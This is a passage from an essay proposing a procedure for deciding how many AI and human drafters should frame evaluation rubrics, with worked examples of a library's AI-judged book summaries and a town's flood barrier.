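Stirling and Coburn say that the most crucial elements in framing any appraisal are the options and perspectives it includes. They suggest an oversight panel of stakeholders, but recruit it in much the same way as the participants, so the choice of panel members also affects the framing. Having an AI model choose the perspectives can't solve this problem either. Fu and colleagues kept a fixed list of roles because a model that picked the roles could inherit or amplify the biases they wanted to reduce.

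The objection is right that no neutral starting point exists, and it applies to anyone who presents the safeguard as neutral. But people can more easily see and challenge a value choice made in selecting drafters than one made in setting weights. A farmer downstream may never notice that a rubric gives protection 60 percent of the weight through three separate criteria, but can read a list of five drafters and see at once that they all live in the town. The farmer can ask for a sixth drafter in one sentence, whereas challenging the weights takes some knowledge of how weights work.

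Mistakes at the higher level are also easier to fix. An unnecessary draft wastes a few dollars if an AI writes it, or a few hours if a person does. In practice, the regress can stop once everyone who objects has had the chance to add a draft or an alternative and none of the additions changes the verdict.

This reply is weakest when the people affected can't object. Residents not yet born and farmers who never hear of the project won't read the list of drafters. A visible procedure can also give a verdict undeserved authority if the council cites "five independent drafts" and nobody asks who wrote them. Researchers could measure whether people contest lists of drafters more often than they contest weights, but I know of no study that has done so.

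### A proposed decision procedure

No experiment has compared decisions made with one draft, two drafts and full approval. The following procedure is therefore a proposal, based on how much a mistake would cost and who would bear it:

1. If the verdict could cause lasting harm, or a serious loss to people with no say in it, use human drafters and formal approval.
2. Otherwise, if an accepted standard already fixes the criteria and a wrong verdict is cheap to correct, use one draft and test it on a sample.
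3. In all other cases, have two models from different developers write drafts, and compute a small grid over the baseline, the horizon and whose interests count.
4. If a reversal turns on a value choice that the people deciding have no right to make alone, move to human drafters and formal approval.

There is little evidence for the second rule. Song and colleagues found that judges with separate rubrics agreed more in fields with professional standards, which suggests that a second draft adds less in those fields. But a standard can leave somebody out, so the first rule comes before the second.

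The third rule would cover a town that wants to buy pumps for the coming winter. One supplier is cheaper, and the other's pumps are quieter and last longer. Each draft gives eight results, because the baseline, the horizon and standing have two options each. If the quieter pumps come out ahead in all eight under both drafts, the town can buy them. If they come out ahead only when the horizon is five winters, the council can choose the horizon itself, since it is spending its own taxpayers' money and can sell the pumps later.

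### A routine scoring task

Suppose a library uses an AI judge to check 2,000 short book summaries against a rubric of ten criteria, such as naming the right author and not giving away the ending. One draft of the rubric is enough, because a bad summary annoys a reader, who can report it, and a librarian can fix it in a minute.

To test it, the library has a second model write its own rubric, also with ten criteria, and applies it to 100 summaries picked at random. This adds 1,000 judge calls to the 20,000 that the main rubric needs, or 5 percent. If no verdict changes, the library can be about 95 percent confident that switching rubrics would change fewer than 3 percent of all its verdicts, because at a true rate of 3 percent the chance of seeing no change in 100 summaries is only

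$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

If 20 verdicts change, a librarian should look for the criterion responsible. Perhaps the second rubric counts any death as a spoiler, even one on the first page. The librarian can settle that without a meeting. If neither model's rubric accounts for readers who listen to the summaries through a screen reader, the test won't reveal the omission, and the library has to rely on complaints.

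### The flood barrier

The barrier falls under the first rule, since it will stand for decades and will flood people who have no vote in the town. A reasonable plan would be:

- Six AI drafts, three from each of two models, so that the town can tell stable differences from noise. At $3.17 each, they cost about $19.
- Five human drafters, including at least one from downstream. Their interviews take 8 to 17 hours of work, counting the interviewer's time.
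- Two days for someone with no stake to match the criteria and prepare the disclosure.
- A grid of eight results, with a barrier life of 40 or 60 years, a discount rate of zero or 3 percent, and the people downstream counted or not. A spreadsheet computes it at once.
- Two hours each for nine council members to approve the structure, and a hearing at the authority responsible for the river, if there is one.

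Apart from the hearing, this takes about 50 hours of people's time. The hours for matching and approval are guesses, but even twice the total hours, at 100 an hour, would cost 10,000 for a project that costs 100 million.

Delay is a more serious cost. The barrier would prevent 4 million a year more in damage than the repairs, so each month of waiting exposes the town to about 330,000 of avoidable damage. The council can avoid most of this delay by having the drafts written and compared while the engineers finish the design, and by setting a date after which any new alternative needs a written reason.
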